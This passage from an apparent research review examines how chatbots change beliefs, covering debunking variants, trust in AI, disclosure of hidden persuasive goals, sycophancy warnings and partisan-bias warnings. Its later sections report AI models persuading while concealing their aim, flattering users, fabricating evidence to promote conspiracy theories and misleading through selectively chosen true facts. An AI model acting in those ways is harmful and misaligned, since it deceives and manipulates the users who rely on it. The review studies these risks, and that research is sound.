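| Just-the-Facts | The model had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | The researchers introduced the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | The researchers announced that the AI would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
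| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| Abstracted Summary | The sentence that participants rated left out their evidence | 13.3 |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline. Its instructions barred the model from using counterevidence, alternative explanations or reasoning, but still required it to clearly present the theory as false. The model used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead. Its opening messages included a request to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of September 11, in 91 per cent of cases. This version made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

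This result is also evidence against simple deference to AI. The model still gave its verdict, so participants could have deferred to it, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. Part of that fall was probably drift, since ratings in the second experiment's control group fell by 1.4 points without any argument. Subtracting that drift leaves about 2.4 points for the combined effect of the verdict, the stories and the appeals to feeling.

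Facts may still persuade partly because people defer to the AI, since hardly anyone can check the melting point of steel in the middle of a chat. Researchers can't test this by removing the facts from the AI's messages.

The No Facts version removed source citations and precise detail along with the facts, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge, and it added other material in their place. Someone who asks why a building collapsed and is invited to think about the victims may feel that the model is dodging the question. That irritation could explain some of the lost effect.

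The sentence that people rate often includes the evidence they gave, so a lower rating might only mean that they had conceded a detail. The two changes to the measurement address this concern, and belief fell just as far when the sentence left the evidence out.

The other null results are imprecise, because each comparison with the baseline could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. The researchers estimate that each version except No Facts has at least a 97 per cent probability of keeping half the effect or more. The Overt version is the least certain, with an estimated effect 1.8 points weaker than the baseline and a 95 per cent credible interval from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger.

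After the conversation, the researchers asked participants why the model had or hadn't persuaded them. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. Those whose belief hadn't fallen complained of thin evidence, but also of bias. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these answers are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups.

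### How much information it takes

The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation itself matters. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons. Relative to the control group, the single message had about 79 per cent of the full dialogue's effect (95 per cent credible interval 58 to 101). Further exchanges may add something, but rapport built over several turns can't be the main reason people change their minds.

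Debunking does not require a lot of text either. The Concise version averaged 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer factual claims, with no detectable loss of effectiveness.

There is probably a lower limit, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against elite competitive debaters on British policy questions. The AI beat the debaters, and after they had trained against it, it still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, about 50 words per message with a minute and a half between messages, its advantage fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits the AI wrote roughly 330 words per conversation, compared with 588 for the Concise version.

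This tie supports the content explanation's prediction that a human who could supply the same facts would do as well as a machine. The test is imperfect because the researchers slowed the AI down instead of speeding the humans up, and because it concerned policy opinions rather than conspiracy beliefs.

Telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive either. *Just the Facts* cites *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) as evidence that instructing a model to persuade with large amounts of information works best. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried the same instruction on newer models and found no overall gain over simply telling the model to persuade. With GPT-4.1, the information instruction raised the share of people on the model's side by 12.7 percentage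 points, compared with 17.1 for the plain instruction.

That finding limits the advice one can draw from the content explanation more than it limits the explanation itself. A model given a plain instruction can still use any number of facts, so Chen and colleagues compared two ways of arguing that both allowed evidence, and did not test arguing without it.

### Trust in AI

In the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. Costello and colleagues have since pooled those data with data from the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, for a total of 2,594 people, and compared the treatment and control groups at different levels of trust. Participants had rated their trust on a seven-point scale before the conversation.

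The effect grew by 2.13 points with each step up the trust scale (95 per cent credible interval 1.09 to 3.16). It was 14.1 points at average trust, 17.4 points one standard deviation above the average, and still 10.7 points one standard deviation below.

The researchers conclude that trust may help modestly but isn't necessary. The claim that it isn't necessary is well supported, but whether its effect is modest depends on which people one compares. In *Just the Facts*, average trust in AI was a little above the middle of the scale, so extending the trend in a straight line gives an effect of about 7 points for people who trust AI least and about 20 for those who trust it most. This is a rough extrapolation, but a threefold difference would not be modest.

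As before, people who trust AI more may simply be readier to believe sources in general. The estimates range from 1.2 to 3.0 points per step across the three experiments, but chance alone could produce that variation. In the most recent experiment alone, the Bayes factor favours no relationship by about 10 to 1.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

People can trust AI in general and still distrust what a particular chatbot is trying to do. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested this in July 2026 and reported the results in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Each of their 1,500 British participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of what the researchers called a campaign promoting it. The model had the same instructions throughout, which were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that this was the goal.

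A control group saw no notice. A second group saw a card stating that their partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. A third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to tell them so. The card quoted those instructions and named the position the chatbot would defend. This group's banner also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

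Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group and by 13.1 points in the group given the AI notice. The 3.7-point limit on the effect of AI disclosure, mentioned in the previous section, comes from comparing these two groups. With the fuller disclosure, support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much.

People learned almost nothing from the AI notice. When asked afterwards who they had been talking to, 98 to 99 per cent of every group said an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no notice. The comparison therefore shows only that reminding people they are talking to an AI makes little difference, and it provides little evidence about whether wariness of AI extends beyond health.

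The fuller disclosure told people something new. Those who received it reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads, and 15.5 per cent openly disagreed with it in the chat, compared with 7.1 per cent of the control group. They didn't get noticeably angrier or leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages. About a fifth of them couldn't recall the disclosure afterwards, so its effect on people who took it in was probably larger than the average effect.

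This seems to contradict the Overt result in *Just the Facts*, where announcing the AI's aim made no detectable difference. Part of the gap may be chance, since the interval for the Overt version includes a loss of just over half the effect. The two disclosures also differed greatly. The Overt announcement was one added sentence in a text that went on to describe the AI as neutral and non-judgmental. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed that the chatbot worked for a campaign and was instructed to hide its purpose, and they kept the warning on screen.

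The setting may also matter. Someone who has just defended a conspiracy theory to researchers probably expects the AI to disagree, so being told that it will adds little, whereas someone chatting about tax policy may not expect the AI to try to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effects of the persuasive aim and the concealment, because their card disclosed both. They also chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other subjects.

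A chatbot can keep most of its influence even after people are told something unflattering about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a model that flattered its users. Warnings about the flattery made people trust the model slightly less and see it as less objective, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. This may be because a flattering chatbot takes the user's side, which gives people less reason to argue back.

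### A machine that favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, came closer to debunking by having GPT-4.1 correct mistaken beliefs. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control increases the supply of good affordable housing, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. The model argued for the economists' view over three rounds and was instructed not to invent evidence.

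Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political side they opposed and might bias its answers. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, while Democrats read that he had donated a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a genuine photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

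Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning made the drop 28 per cent smaller (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). Among people who had held the belief firmly, 34.4 per cent of those in the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22.1 per cent after the stronger warning.

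Another group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased, which mentioned no party. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this one did, so the reduction came from the suggestion that the AI favored the opposing party.

DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random before the conversations, so their result is firmer evidence about neutrality than the ratings Ballot and colleagues collected afterwards. The model's instructions were the same for everyone, so content alone can't explain the loss.

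However, the warnings may have done more than lower the AI's credibility. People who read the stronger one wrote more and argued more, which suggests that it turned a conversation about economics into a partisan argument. Even if the loss of influence came entirely from lower credibility, that would not show that the AI had persuaded people because they saw it as especially neutral, since any speaker can lose influence by seeming partisan.

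A human expert could lose influence in the same way. That would fit the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which found no significant label effect. Neither label, "AI" or "expert", suggested that the source had a stake in the argument. Even with the stronger warning, the correction kept nearly three quarters of its effect, which is hard to explain if the facts contribute little.

### When the facts are false

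This does not mean that the facts have to be true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory and allowed them to make up evidence. The 3,996 American participants knew they were talking to an AI. Each chose a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75, so their belief could rise or fall.

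In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Standard GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Its safeguards hardly ever stopped it from promoting a conspiracy theory.

In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour of the theory, a difference the averages do not show. But participants rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

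Given these results, the content explanation can only be that people respond to what looks like relevant evidence. In a short chat, they have little means of telling whether it is real. Trust in the speaker may matter here, because people who don't check a claim are relying on its source. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued. If trust merely went along with openness to good evidence, those people should have been less persuaded by bad evidence.

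In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its debunking remained about as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but the rise in belief when it argued for a theory shrank to 4.6 points. The researchers hadn't registered this experiment separately in advance and treat its results as exploratory.

Under that instruction, the share of false claims in the arguments for conspiracies dropped from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. In about 15 per cent of those conversations, the model failed to make the case for the theory, and often argued against it after setting out the facts. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect. It did so largely by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which shows that a model can mislead people with statements that would each pass a fact-check.

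False beliefs created this way were not hard to undo. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

The fourth experiment used newer models and again allowed invented evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.
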